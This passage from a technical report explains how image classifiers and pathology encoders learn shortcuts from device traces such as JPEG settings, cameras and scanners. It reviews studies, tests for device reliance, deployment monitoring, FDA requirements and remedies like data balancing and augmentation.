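Here n is the number of images, and m is the number of settings or the number of classes, whichever is smaller. Suppose 100 pictures of two manufacturers' bottles come from two phones, with 45, 5, 5 and 45 pictures in the four combinations of phone and manufacturer. Each expected count is 25, so χ² = 4 × 20²/25 = 64 and V = √(64/100) = 0.8. With two devices and two classes, V is the absolute value of the phi coefficient.

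V between JPEG settings and categories was only 0.047 in the usual ImageNet collection, which has 1,000 categories, and 0.067 in the larger one, which has about 21,000. Stojnić and colleagues then compared networks of four designs trained on each collection. The networks trained on the larger collection consistently carried more information about processing and cameras, and traces disturbed their answers more.

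This comparison is weak evidence for the shortcut explanation because the larger collection also has many more pictures and categories, and the training procedures differed slightly. V can also be above zero by chance. When classes outnumber settings and the two are unrelated, V is roughly √(classes/images), which is about 0.03 for the smaller collection and 0.04 for the larger. Without a correction for this, the published values overstate the association between classes and settings.

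### Tying JPEG settings to categories

Stojnić and colleagues got much stronger evidence from a controlled experiment. They chose 22 JPEG settings and randomly assigned one to each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. They then recompressed every training picture, using its category's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise. V is roughly equal to p in this design, so they could directly set the strength of the link between category and JPEG setting. They trained a new ResNet-50 for each value of p.

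At p = 0, a classifier could barely beat chance at identifying the JPEG setting from the network's embeddings. As p rose, the classifier became more accurate, and JPEG settings disrupted the network's predictions more. The network's accuracy on ordinary test pictures did not noticeably fall at low p, but it fell further as p increased. Its accuracy rose on test pictures recompressed with the same pairing of JPEG setting and label as in training. This combination of results is what a network that uses the JPEG setting as a shortcut should produce.

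The pictures and the overall mix of settings were much the same across values of p, so the pairing must have caused the change. Comparing p = 0 with the original ImageNet is harder to interpret, because recompression at random settings may itself teach a network to ignore JPEG marks.

When Stojnić and colleagues tied JPEG compression more strongly to the categories, resizing, camera make and aperture also became easier to predict from the embeddings, although none of these was tied to the categories. The networks seem to have become more sensitive to fine pixel patterns in general. The researchers found the same trend when they tied picture size to category instead, and with two networks of a different design.

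In another version of the experiment, some categories had a single setting each, while pictures in the other categories had random settings. This seemed to have a stronger effect than tying only a share of the pictures in every category to a setting. The likely reason, based on LaBonte and Muthukumar's theory, is that a category with only one setting contains no counterexamples.

The experiment does not establish how much harm the natural links do. ImageNet's V of 0.047 corresponds to a p of about 5%, and weak links in this experiment did not noticeably reduce accuracy. But JPEG is only one trace, and the links between subjects and camera settings in web pictures appear to be much stronger.

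### Camera settings and captions

About 40 million pictures in Re-LAION-2B, a collection of web images with captions, still carry their camera data. Stojnić and colleagues used a program to sort the captions into 6,238 topics and found plausible links between topics and camera settings. Pictures with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Pictures of weddings and eyewear differ in aperture, and pictures of birds and kitchens differ in exposure time.

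They then made three training sets of 6.4 million pictures each. The first was a random sample (V = 0.255). For the second, they kept only pictures from the 40 most common topics within each combination of manufacturer, aperture, exposure and ISO, which strengthened the link (V = 0.396). For the third, they evened out the topics within each combination, which weakened it (V = 0.166).

Image-text networks trained on the strengthened set were consistently the most affected by traces and the worst at recognising objects. Those trained on the weakened set tended to be the least affected and were the best at recognising objects. A classifier's accuracy at predicting the camera data from the embeddings showed a less clear pattern.

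These results are weaker evidence for the shortcut explanation than the JPEG experiment, because choosing different pictures also changes their subject matter. Topics common in the random sample were also among the most common in the other two sets, but their shares differed. Keeping only 40 topics for each combination of settings probably made the pictures less varied, which could itself make a network worse at recognising objects. The pictures with camera data are also a small part of the collection and may not resemble the rest.

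### From the early layers to the output

Stojnić and colleagues checked whether a network's early layers pick up device traces by using a classifier to predict JPEG settings from each of the five successive blocks of layers in ResNet-50. The predictions were already good after the second block and better after the third.

The training data affected how readable the traces were in the later blocks. In the network trained on the original ImageNet, the traces became harder to read towards the output. In a network trained with a strong link between JPEG setting and category, they became easier to read all the way to the output. The same happened with traces of resizing, which had no added link to the categories.

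A network picks up device traces early and then partly discards them, unless it can use them to predict the label. This helps explain why an encoder can contain a trace without making errors because of it.

### Why self-supervised encoders are less sensitive

A self-supervised encoder is not trained to predict categories or captions, so a link between cameras and subjects is of no direct use to it. The alterations made to pictures during training, called augmentations, also matter. If both copies of a picture have the same warm colour cast, the network can use the cast to match them. Randomly recolouring, blurring or greying each copy makes the cast and the finest pixel patterns unreliable clues.

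Ramos and colleagues tested the second explanation by training an image-text network with and without the colour and blur augmentations used for DINOv2. The augmentations greatly reduced both the information about processing that a classifier could recover from the network and the effect of processing on the network's predictions. Their effect on camera information was smaller and less consistent. Augmentation can't be the only cause, because SigLIP, an image-text encoder trained without heavy augmentation, also carries less information about attributes such as JPEG compression.

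Self-supervised encoders trained to match two altered copies of the same picture can also learn device traces, because any trace that survives the alterations helps to match the copies.

### A sensitivity that helps to detect generated images

Frozen CLIP embeddings separate real photographs from AI-generated images surprisingly well. Stojnić and colleagues suspected that this was partly because the embeddings are sensitive to traces, since fine pixel patterns are among the few things that distinguish a good fake. They used their ResNet-50 networks as detectors on images from 19 sources. The network trained on the original ImageNet averaged 57.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Networks trained with strong links between JPEG setting and category did noticeably better overall, but accuracy on images from the generator DALL-E stayed between 57.4% and 57.5%.

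This supports their explanation but does not prove that such networks detect the generator's own marks, because a network sensitive to JPEG could also use the mismatched file formats in many test collections.

Generated images may also contain imitations of device traces. Stojnić and colleagues trained a network on pictures of the ImageNet categories made by the generator Stable Diffusion, all saved at the same high JPEG quality. From the network's embeddings, a classifier correctly predicted JPEG settings 29.9% of the time and resizing 61.6% of the time, not far below the 37.3% and 63.4% for a network trained on real photographs. The researchers had expected the generated pictures to lack traces of cameras and processing. Perhaps the generator had learned to reproduce the traces that accompany each subject in its training data.

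### Hospitals in the embeddings of pathology encoders

Researchers have also trained encoders specifically for pathology, often called "pathology foundation models". Most learn by self-supervision from very large numbers of tissue patches, but they have proved highly sensitive to where a slide came from. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, point out that self-supervised methods capture any differences in the data, including technical ones. Two copies of the same patch share a stain and a scanner, which can help the network distinguish them from patches of other slides. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) adds that even large slide collections often come from few institutions, so an encoder may be trained on only a narrow range of stains and scanners.

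An early comparison came from de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*. They took about 2,000 tissue patches, covering five types of cancer and five medical centres, and found the 50 nearest neighbours of each patch in the embeddings of ten encoders. Their "robustness index" is a ratio, counted over all patches:

R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

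If 30 of the 50 neighbours share the patch's cancer type and 40 share its centre, R is 0.75. A value below 1 means that the centre has more influence than the cancer type on which patches the encoder treats as similar. Only one of the ten encoders, Virchow2, scored above 1, with 1.2. The table shows four of the others, with the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on their embeddings:

| Encoder | Robustness index | Accuracy for cancer type | Accuracy for medical centre |
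|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 83.0% | 99.3% |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 82.9% | 98.7% |
| UNI | 0.88 | 71.3% | 95.6% |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 75.4% | 96.0% |

De Jong and colleagues also checked where the misleading neighbours came from when a nearest-neighbour classifier predicted the wrong cancer type. If the centre had no influence, about 20% would come from the same centre as the test patch. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. The encoder placed patches from one centre so close together that they outvoted patches of the right cancer type from other centres.

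The index is a rough measure because each slide supplied ten patches, and neighbours from the same slide share both cancer type and centre, which pulls the ratio towards 1. The ranking of encoders seems more dependable than the exact values. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) used a different measure on 20 encoders and ranked them similarly on three benchmarks, with a correlation of about 0.90.

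Kömen and colleagues extended the work to 20 encoders, 34 medical centres and 28 types of tissue or disease. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of them work, a classifier could identify a patch's hospital from the embeddings with 88–98% accuracy, and every encoder had robustness deficits. In one case, a model built on such an encoder classified a clearly malignant patch as normal with high confidence because the patch came from a hospital the model associated with healthy tissue. This is the same kind of shortcut as the phone rule in the bottle experiment, except that hospitals differ in how they cut and stain tissue as well as in their scanners.

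### The same slides on five scanners

*Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 pathology encoders and a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs. To isolate the scanner's effect, the team scanned 384 breast-cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital on five machines: two Grundium models, a Philips and two Hamamatsu scanners of the same model.

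Each slide scanned on one machine was matched to the most similar embedding among the 384 scans from another. Ideally, the match would always be the same slide. Between one of the Grundium scanners and the Philips, it was the same slide 81.8% of the time with the encoder CONCHv1.5 but only 25.8% with Phikon-v2. Between the two Hamamatsu machines, matching was almost perfect with every encoder, so differences between scanner models caused most of the mismatches.

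The ResNet-50 gave the most similar embeddings to two scans of the same slide, but only because it gave similar embeddings to all slides. It was among the worst at finding the right slide, so judging the encoders by this similarity would have been misleading.

Thiringer and colleagues then trained classifiers on slides from a public American collection and applied them to the Stockholm slides. The tasks included grading tumours and predicting whether they carried particular hormone receptors. AUC was largely similar across scanners, though for tumour grading it was consistently lower on one Grundium scanner. The predicted probabilities were less stable and shifted systematically between most pairs of scanners. A clinic using one fixed threshold would therefore detect a different share of the tumours depending on its scanner, as in the earlier example where a new scanner made every pixel brighter.

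The shifts also changed yes-or-no answers. Thiringer and colleagues measured agreement among the answers for a slide's five scans, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It ranged from about 0.4 to 0.85, depending on the encoder and task.

Scale did not reliably make encoders less sensitive to the scanner. Virchow2, trained on 3.1 million slides, was among the most sensitive in Thiringer and colleagues' test, although it had the best robustness index in de Jong and colleagues' test. The two results are compatible because an encoder can keep cancer types well separated across hospitals and still shift every embedding when the scanner changes, far enough to confuse one breast tumour with another. Thiringer and colleagues' test is therefore the better guide to how an encoder will behave after a change of scanner.

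Image-text training seems to help in pathology, in contrast to the results with ordinary photographs. CONCH and CONCHv1.5, which learned partly from captions, were among the most consistent encoders across scanners, and Kömen and colleagues also found that image-text encoders did relatively well. The evidence is thin because it comes from few encoders, and PLIP is a counterexample. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) found that this image-text encoder grouped slides strongly by medical centre, while KEEP, another image-text encoder, did so far less strongly.

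Other studies also find that the scanner matters but differ on how serious the problem is. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) compared images of the same specimens from seven scanners and concluded that existing pathology encoders suffer from scanner bias. In controlled tests on soft-tissue tumours, *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models* found UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN encouragingly robust, particularly when the classifier's training set included a few slides with varied staining.

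### Current vision-language models

Few studies directly test complete vision-language models. In the closest one, Im and colleagues found that CLIP often failed on automatically exposed pictures. When a program instead chose the picture that gave the most confident answer from the 27 manual settings, CLIP's accuracy rose by 33 percentage points to 82.5% on ImageNet-ES and by 23 points to 61.1% on Diverse. Training on a vast number of web pictures had evidently not prepared it for poor exposure. These failures belong with those on unfamiliar equipment and provide little evidence about shortcuts.

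Some chat assistants pass pictures through a CLIP-type encoder before a language model produces the answer. Device traces could reach the language model that way, but Ramos, Stojnić, Im and their colleagues did not test whether the traces change an assistant's answers.

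## How to test whether a classifier relies on the device

A classifier's features can contain information about the device that the classifier doesn't use, so developers also have to check how its predictions change with the device. The tests for this differ a lot in strength, and the easiest to run is the weakest.

### Predicting the device from the features

The developer can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the device from the trained classifier's features, as researchers have done with pretrained encoders. If the probe beats chance on images of new patients, the features contain information about the device.

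The right chance level can be higher than it looks. If 90% of scanner A's images show disease and 90% of scanner B's do not, a probe can name the scanner 90% of the time from features that reveal nothing but the disease. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *SHORTKIT-ML*, which describes a toolkit for finding shortcuts in medical images, therefore define the warning sign as:

I(E; A | Y) > 0

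E stands for the features, A for an attribute such as the scanner, and Y for the label. The quantity on the left, conditional mutual information, is zero if the features add no information about A once you know Y. A simple approximation is to train and test the probe on diseased patients alone, then on healthy patients alone.

A classifier can encode which device took an image without using that information, so even a perfect probe doesn't prove that it relies on the device. Suppose a network computes two features, s for a shadow on the lung and c for the scanner (+1 or −1), and its last layer computes the score 2s + 0·c. A probe can identify the scanner from c every time, even though changing c never changes the score. Bender and colleagues' photoacoustic models behaved much like this when machine and disease were unrelated in the training data.

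A probe can also miss information that is there. In chest X-ray features, Cajas and colleagues found that probes detected patients' sex but not their race, while several other methods flagged both. However, three of the 13 methods in their toolkit always flagged artificial data that contained no shortcut. Of the other ten, only two to four flagged race, so the probes may not have missed much. The tests covered sex, age and race, but not equipment.

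### Results for each combination of device and label

Counting errors separately for each device and label requires no new images, only a record of which device took each one. Suppose a classifier gets these results on 1,000 test images:

| | Diseased | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner A | 445 of 450 right (98.9%) | 5 of 50 right (10%) |
| Scanner B | 5 of 50 right (10%) | 445 of 450 right (98.9%) |

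The classifier's accuracy is 90% overall, on each scanner, and among both diseased and healthy patients. The problem shows up only when accuracy is calculated separately for each of the four combinations of scanner and disease status. The classifier labels 98% of scanner A's patients and 2% of scanner B's as diseased, which is nearly what it would do if it based its predictions on the scanner alone.

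The developer should report sensitivity and specificity for each device, at the threshold the clinic will use. An AUC for each device can't replace them, because it stays the same if the trace a device leaves in its images shifts every score by the same amount.

Suppose a classifier has high sensitivity and low specificity on the device that mostly scanned sick patients in training, and the opposite pattern on the other device. This suggests that it relies on the device, but differences between the patients may explain part of the pattern. If staff send obvious cases to scanner A, the 50 diseased patients on scanner B may have early disease that is hard for any classifier to detect.

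The rare cells also need enough images. With 100 test images in the same proportions, each rare cell would have five, and one correct answer out of five is compatible with a true accuracy between about 4% and 62%. If each class came from its own devices, as in the bottle set with perfect pairing, the rare cells would be empty and this test would be impossible.

### Leaving one device out

With images from five scanners, a developer can train a classifier on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each scanner has been left out once. The developer should compare each score with that of a classifier trained on the same number of images from all five scanners and tested on the same images. Otherwise, a low score might only mean that the excluded scanner's patients are harder to diagnose.

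A large gap between the two classifiers shows that the first depends on having seen the device in training, but not that it learned a shortcut. Menéndez Fernández-Miranda and colleagues trained an X-ray network on images from a single machine, so it had no device shortcut to learn, yet it still failed on General Electric images.

A small gap doesn't prove the classifier is safe either. If the excluded scanner produces images much like those from one of the other four and scans a similar mix of patients, a shortcut will work on it too. The test is most useful to a hospital that expects to buy new equipment.

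### Matching the test images

In a matched test, the developer pairs each diseased patient with a healthy one who is similar in factors such as age, symptoms and the scanner used. A classifier that relied on differences in these factors will score lower than it did on unmatched patients. For example, the performance of Badgeley and colleagues' hip-fracture model fell to chance when the patients were fully matched.

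To isolate the device's effect, it helps to match sick and healthy patients first on everything except the device, then on the device as well. The first step may lower the score simply because healthy patients are harder to tell from sick ones when they have the same symptoms. Only a further drop in the second step is evidence that the classifier relies on the device. The hip study did not isolate the scanner in this way.

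Matching discards a lot of data. In the example with scanners A and B, matching on the scanner keeps 50 diseased and 50 healthy patients from each and discards the other 800. Accuracy on the remaining 200 is 54.5%. Matching can't correct for anything the hospital did not record.

### Removing or reversing the link

If m is the share of test images whose device matches the label in the way it usually did in training, the classifier in the example has an accuracy of:

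accuracy = 0.989m + 0.10(1 − m)

This gives 90% at m = 0.9, about 54% at m = 0.5 and about 19% at m = 0.1. The line should be flat for a classifier that ignores the device, provided the patients on each machine are equally hard to diagnose. The developer should also check the AUC and the probabilities, which can go wrong while accuracy stays flat, as in the earlier example with a 70% link.

Reweighting old test images only changes how much each of the four cells counts, whereas collecting new images can add information. If staff assign patients to scanners at random, the device is no longer correlated with severity, age or anything else about the patient, recorded or not. Any remaining difference between the scanners' results must come from the scanners or how staff operate them. Hospitals can rarely randomize patients who are too ill to move, but a factory photographing bottles could easily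 assign them to cameras at random.

Developers can use software to reverse some links between class and device without taking new images. A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on JPEG compression can compress only images from the class that was uncompressed in training, then check whether the classifier assigns them to the class that was compressed. This tests only for the trace the developer suspected, and compression may also remove detail the classifier needs.

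### The same object on two devices

The most direct test is to capture each object with two different devices and compare the classifier's predictions, as researchers have done with tissue slides and photographs. Because both images show the same object, a difference in the predictions can't come from a different mix of patients.

Suppose 200 slides are each scanned on scanners A and B. The classifier labels 75 slides as tumours on both scans and 75 as healthy on both. Of the other 50, it labels 45 as tumours only on scanner A and 5 only on scanner B. If the scanners had no systematic effect, the 50 disagreements should split about evenly. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about once in 240 million tries.

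Some disagreement is normal even on one device, as Cidon and colleagues saw with photographs taken a second apart on the same phone. A second scan on scanner A would show how much disagreement to expect without a change of device. The developer should also compare the scores, because a shift too small to change many answers at the current threshold may matter if the threshold changes.

A paired test shows that the device changes the classifier's answer, but not why. The classifier might have learned a link between scanner and diagnosis from its training data. Or scanner A might produce darker images, which would push answers towards "tumour" even if scanner and diagnosis had been unrelated in training. To find out which, the developer can train a second classifier on data with the link removed or reversed and repeat the test. If the shift disappears or changes direction, the link was responsible.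 Ricker and colleagues used this approach in their reversed JPEG experiment.

Paired images of patients are harder to get because a second X-ray or CT scan exposes them to more radiation. A phantom, an object built to imitate part of the body, avoids this but can't reproduce the variety of real disease.

### Why heatmaps often miss the device

Developers often check a classifier with a heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that most affected the output. One common method, SHAP, hides different combinations of image patches, measures how the output changes, and scores each patch by its contribution to the output.

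A heatmap works best when the clue is in one place. If a device trace covers 49 equal patches and each contributes equally, SHAP gives each patch about 2% of the credit, and the map shows only a faint, even background. A heatmap also shows where the useful pixels are, but not which property of them the classifier used. If the trace lies over a tumour, the map may highlight the tumour, and the developer will probably take that as a good sign.

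In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) compared heatmaps with the cruder method of blacking out parts of the image. They used 93,203 chest X-rays from the PadChest dataset and trained separate networks on full images, images with the lungs blacked out, and images showing only the lungs. To hide the lungs' shape as well, they repeated the masking with rectangular boxes.

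Networks trained and tested on X-rays without the lungs still did well. With the whole box around the lungs blacked out, their lowest AUC for any of five conditions was 0.74, for pneumonia, compared with 0.60 for a simple model that used only birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray. Networks trained on full images also did better on images without the lungs than on images of the lungs alone, for all five conditions. A radiology resident with five years' experience found only 2 of 35 cases in images without the lungs.

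Some of the information outside the lungs is legitimate. An enlarged heart is visible there, and fluid around the lungs can extend beyond the mask. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted pacemakers, which are easy to understand, and sometimes the edges of the image, for no apparent reason. Sourget and colleagues warn that SHAP may not detect noise from particular scanners or settings. Their results are good evidence that the networks used something other than the lungs, but don't show that it came from the scanner.

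The study's second dataset contained 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye, some showing glaucoma, taken with three cameras. Doctors diagnose glaucoma mainly from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, by comparing the disc with the hollow cup inside it. Networks given only the disc had an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.58 for networks given only the rest of the image, so there was no obvious sign of a shortcut.

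The researchers then enlarged the visible area around the disc for one class only. The AUC of the disc-only networks rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement they tried, so these networks were evidently very sensitive to the size of the visible disc, which is not by itself a sign of glaucoma. A heatmap of the full-image network highlighted the disc but couldn't show whether the network was comparing the cup with the disc or only measuring the disc's size. It also highlighted the border of the eye, where one camera adds text and another crops the picture, so heatmaps can find device marks that stay in one place.

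Masking has a similar blind spot. A network that sees only the lungs or the disc can still read any scanner noise inside them.

### Monitoring after deployment

Once a classifier is in use, correct labels may arrive late or never. *KS(conf)* (Sun and Lampert, 2018) describes a monitor that needs only the classifier's confidence in each answer. The system records the confidences for a reference set of images while an expert confirms that conditions are normal. It then uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the confidences for each new batch with those for the reference set.

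For every confidence level, the test compares the share of images below that level in the batch and in the reference, and takes the largest gap. If 50% of the reference images but 57% of the new ones have a confidence below 0.9, the gap at that level is 0.07. The alarm goes off when the largest gap exceeds approximately:

θ = √[ ln(2/α) / (2m) ]

where m is the number of images in the batch and α is the accepted rate of false alarms. With α = 1%, Sun and Lampert give these more exact thresholds:

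| Images in the batch | Gap needed for an alarm |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.489 |
| 100 | 0.161 |
| 1,000 | 0.051 |
| 10,000 | 0.016 |

A gap of 0.07 would therefore trigger an alarm with 1,000 images but not with 100. Detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many images. A clinic that tests one batch a day at this setting should expect three or four false alarms a year.

With batches of 1,000 images, the monitor detected all 11 new image sources tested (ten kinds of animal and a set of video frames) on each of five networks. Monitors that measured only a fall in average confidence missed some sources. For example, photographs of bobcats raised the networks' confidence, although "bobcat" was not one of their categories.

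Sun and Lampert also imitated camera faults by altering ordinary photographs:

| Simulated fault | Result |
|---|---|
| Blur | Reliable alarms with all five networks |
| Random noise | No alarm for weak noise with two networks; reliable alarms for strong noise with all five |
| 1% of pixels stuck at black or white | Affected most networks, but hardly changed NASNetAlarge |
| Brightness halved | Alarms with four networks, but not with NASNetAlarge |
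| Picture rotated or upside down | Easy to detect |
| Red and blue swapped | Detectable with moderately large batches |
| Picture mirrored left to right | No noticeable change with any network |

A missing alarm isn't always a failure, because a network that tolerates dim pictures may still classify them correctly. The researchers did not measure this, since they had no correct labels to compare against. They also did not test a real second camera, which could leave subtler marks than these faults.

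A new scanner can go unnoticed because few images come from it. If it supplies 5% of a clinic's images, it can shift the overall distribution by at most 0.05, just under the threshold for a batch of 1,000. Testing each machine's images as a separate batch avoids this problem.

The monitor also can't detect a change in the labels alone because, as Sun and Lampert point out, without correct labels one can only notice changes in the input images. For example, a classifier might rely only on which phone took the picture and ignore the bottle. If the two manufacturers swap phones and each phone takes as many pictures as before, the classifier will give the same confidences as before and be wrong every time.

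A classifier that uses both the device and the object is easier to detect. In the earlier worked example with a 90% link, confidence was 97% when the device and the core feature agreed and 69% when they disagreed. Reversing the link cuts the share of images on which they agree from 74% to 26%. That drop of 0.48 exceeds the 0.29 threshold for a batch of only 30 images, so it should trigger an alarm. The monitor is therefore least useful for classifiers that depend most on the device.

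A classifier can also be wrong with high confidence. NASNetAlarge, one of the best networks of its time, was more confident about images of random black and white pixels than about ordinary photographs, and it labelled all the random images "window screen". Single-image detectors also have trouble, as the overlapping scores on ImageNet-ES showed. To find confident errors, a hospital needs correct diagnoses for at least a sample of patients from each machine, including patients the classifier called healthy.

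### What US regulators require and recommend

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets binding equipment requirements for one narrow type of imaging AI in *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging*, a final order published on 17 June 2026. The order covers machine-learning software that takes measurements from radiology images and has a predetermined change control plan, which sets out in advance how the manufacturer may modify the software. The FDA created the category for a program that measures how much of its blood the heart pumps out with each beat.

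Manufacturers in this category must:

- test on data independent of the training data, with enough cases from important subsets, such as those defined by how the images were acquired, to give performance estimates and confidence intervals for the intended patients and equipment;
- describe the important subsets in the training data;
- describe compatible imaging hardware and protocols in the labelling, along with situations in which the software may fail.

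The FDA's current advice on AI-enabled medical devices more generally is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft of non-binding recommendations marked "Not for implementation". It was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finishing it a priority for the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

In the draft, the FDA recommends that manufacturers list compatible input devices and acquisition protocols. It also warns that the systems producing a program's inputs can change without users noticing. According to FDA Law Blog's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient*, the recommended subgroup analyses generally include analyses by clinical site and by the equipment that acquired the data. The FDA also recommends checking, where feasible, whether results are repeatable and reproducible, possibly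 with phantoms. The same article, as republished by Mondaq, adds that performance tests should use data from sites not used for training.

Public information about equipment has been scarce. A study led by Mihir Khunte of Brown University found that very few FDA-cleared imaging programs disclosed the machine specifications in their clinical studies, according to Allegretto, in *Do AI validation studies leave out key information?*

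The final order does not specifically require a test with the link reversed or with the same patient scanned on two machines. It lists sensitivity and specificity among the acceptable performance measures but lets the manufacturer choose which to report. In the two-scanner example, the classifier is 90% accurate on both scanners, so reporting accuracy for each would hide the problem, but reporting sensitivity and specificity for each would reveal it.

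## What reduces the dependence on equipment

When tests show that a classifier relies on the device, changing the training images is usually the most dependable remedy. If each device captures every class equally often, recognising the device does not help to predict the label, so training is less likely to produce a classifier that relies on it.

### Photographing every class with every device

A laboratory with five phones and a budget for 1,000 bottle photographs could take 100 of each manufacturer's bottles with each phone. It should also spread the photographers, rooms and dates evenly across the bottle manufacturers. Dates matter because a machine's trace can change. Bender and colleagues point out that sensors wear out and equipment makers update software. A clinic that scans healthy volunteers first and patients later could therefore link trace to diagnosis even if it uses only one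 machine.

Adding devices can leave the shortcut in place if the devices aren't balanced across classes. In the bottle experiment, training on photos from two phones that had each photographed both manufacturers' bottles worked far better than training on photos from four phones that had each photographed only one manufacturer's.

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found the same problem in hospital data. They used four public collections of chest X-rays and nine labels, such as pneumonia. For each label, they trained one network on a single collection and another on that collection plus a second, then tested both networks on new images from both sources. They scored each network by its lowest accuracy among four groups of images, those with and without the label from each hospital.

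Adding the second collection lowered this score in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), although half of the groups in the test came from the added hospital. The share rose to 51% when the number of training images was held constant.

In 37 of the 47 cases, the network became more accurate on images where a guess based on the hospital would be right and less accurate on the rest, as expected if it used the hospital as a shortcut. Part of the decline may have a simpler cause, since adding images with little disease makes a network less likely to predict disease at any hospital.

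Extra data almost always improved detection of cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, but often made pneumonia detection worse. Compton and colleagues suggest that cardiomegaly is easier to see, so the network relies less on cues about which hospital the image came from. This fits the log-odds rule, in which a reliable core feature outweighs cues from the device.

### The cost of balancing old data

A developer who can't collect new images can discard some of the old ones. Compton and colleagues removed healthy images from the collection with less disease until the disease was equally common in both. This can remove most of a collection. Pneumonia appears in 6.82% of one collection's 243,000 images and 1.31% of another's 113,000, so matching the two rates means discarding about 91,000 of the 113,000.

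Balancing improved the score in 45 of the 47 cases where the second collection had done harm, but only 33 of those balanced sets beat training on one hospital alone. It lowered the score in 26 of the 61 cases where the second collection had helped, probably because it removed so many images.

Weighting keeps all the images. If the four combinations of two devices and two labels have 450, 50, 50 and 450 images, counting each image in the two smaller groups nine times balances the groups. But those 100 images then carry half of the total weight, and a large network may memorise them. Compton and colleagues cite earlier work in which weighting did about as well as discarding images.

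Even balanced data can leave some dependence on the device. If an image doesn't clearly reveal its scanner, a faint shadow might be disease scanned on one machine or healthy tissue scanned on another. The best answer depends on how often each combination of scanner and diagnosis occurs, which can change after training. In the X-ray study, balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The hospital was also hardest to identify from the atelectasis network's features (93% accuracy, compared with 99%).

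Balancing addresses correlation shift. It prepares a classifier for unfamiliar devices only if they resemble the ones in the training set.

### When device and label coincide completely

If the four combinations have 500, 0, 0 and 500 images, weighting cannot help because two of the combinations have no images to weight. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) calls this the extreme case of a spurious correlation, in which some combinations of label and attribute are absent.

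When the pairing is perfect, the data provide no basis for choosing between a rule based on the object and one based on the device. In the perfectly paired bottle set, the print rule and the phone rule have the same loss overall, on each phone and for each manufacturer. Any preference between them has to come from the training procedure or from knowledge outside the dataset.

Removing all information about the device doesn't solve the problem. Let Z be the features that remain, D the device and Y the label. If D determines Y, the features cannot contain more information about Y than about D:

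I(Z; Y) ≤ I(Z; D)

Here I is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity gives no information about the other. If I(Z; D) is zero, I(Z; Y) must be zero too. With this training set, a program that removes all information about the phone therefore removes all information about the manufacturer as well. If it removes only some of the information about the phone, the data gives it no basis for keeping the print and discarding the traces left by the phone.

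The missing information has to come from elsewhere. A developer who knows that JPEG marks are irrelevant can recompress every picture at random settings. A small set of pictures with the missing combinations would also make it possible to retrain the last layer. The simplest option, available to the bottle laboratory, is to swap the phones and take more pictures.

### Augmentation

Augmentation, which alters training images at random, can stop a device trace from predicting the label, but only if the alterations disrupt that trace. When Jackson and colleagues randomised colour and brightness, ResNet34 still told the manufacturers apart 97.5% of the time, so the changes did little harm to performance on the task. But networks with full-size inputs still recognised the phones almost perfectly, and converting the images to greyscale made little further difference, so colour changes alone would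 probably not have fixed the bottle classifier.

Stojnić and colleagues tested stronger combinations of image changes on ResNet-50 networks trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Blur made the networks less sensitive to processing such as JPEG compression, but had little effect on their sensitivity to cameras. Combining blur with colour changes and conversion to grey reduced both sensitivities, but lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by about one percentage point.

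The same augmentations improved accuracy on three collections of unusual pictures:

| Test collection | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 26.4% | 30.0% |
| ImageNet-R (art, cartoons and other renditions) | 34.5% | 37.7% |
| ImageNet-C (digitally altered photographs) | 44.2% | 45.0% |

Lower sensitivity to cameras may not have caused these gains. Training a network partly on grey pictures directly prepares it for black-and-white drawings, and training it on blurred pictures prepares it for the blurred photographs in ImageNet-C.

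Digital changes can also be a poor imitation of a real camera. Baek and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 with several kinds of augmentation, and in some versions replaced half of the training images with real photographs taken at varied camera settings:

| Added to ordinary cropping and flipping | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| Basic colour changes | 85.8% | 51.7% | 50.4% |
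| Basic and advanced digital changes | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Real photographs | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| Real photographs and all digital changes | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

Training with the advanced digital changes helped considerably with digitally altered pictures but not with real changes of exposure. Training with real photographs helped with real exposure changes, but the same camera took the training and test photographs, so the result may not carry over to another camera.

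Augmentation can reduce both correlation shift and unfamiliar-device shift, and it needs no images from the new device. The main danger is that it can damage the core feature. For example, blur strong enough to hide a phone's sharpening may also hide the shape of the dots in a batch code.

### Stain normalisation and scanner harmonisation

Pathologists commonly stain tissue with a blue-purple dye and a pink one. Stain normalisation estimates the shade of each dye in a slide and how much of it is at each pixel, then redraws the slide in standard shades. Stain augmentation instead varies the shades at random during training.

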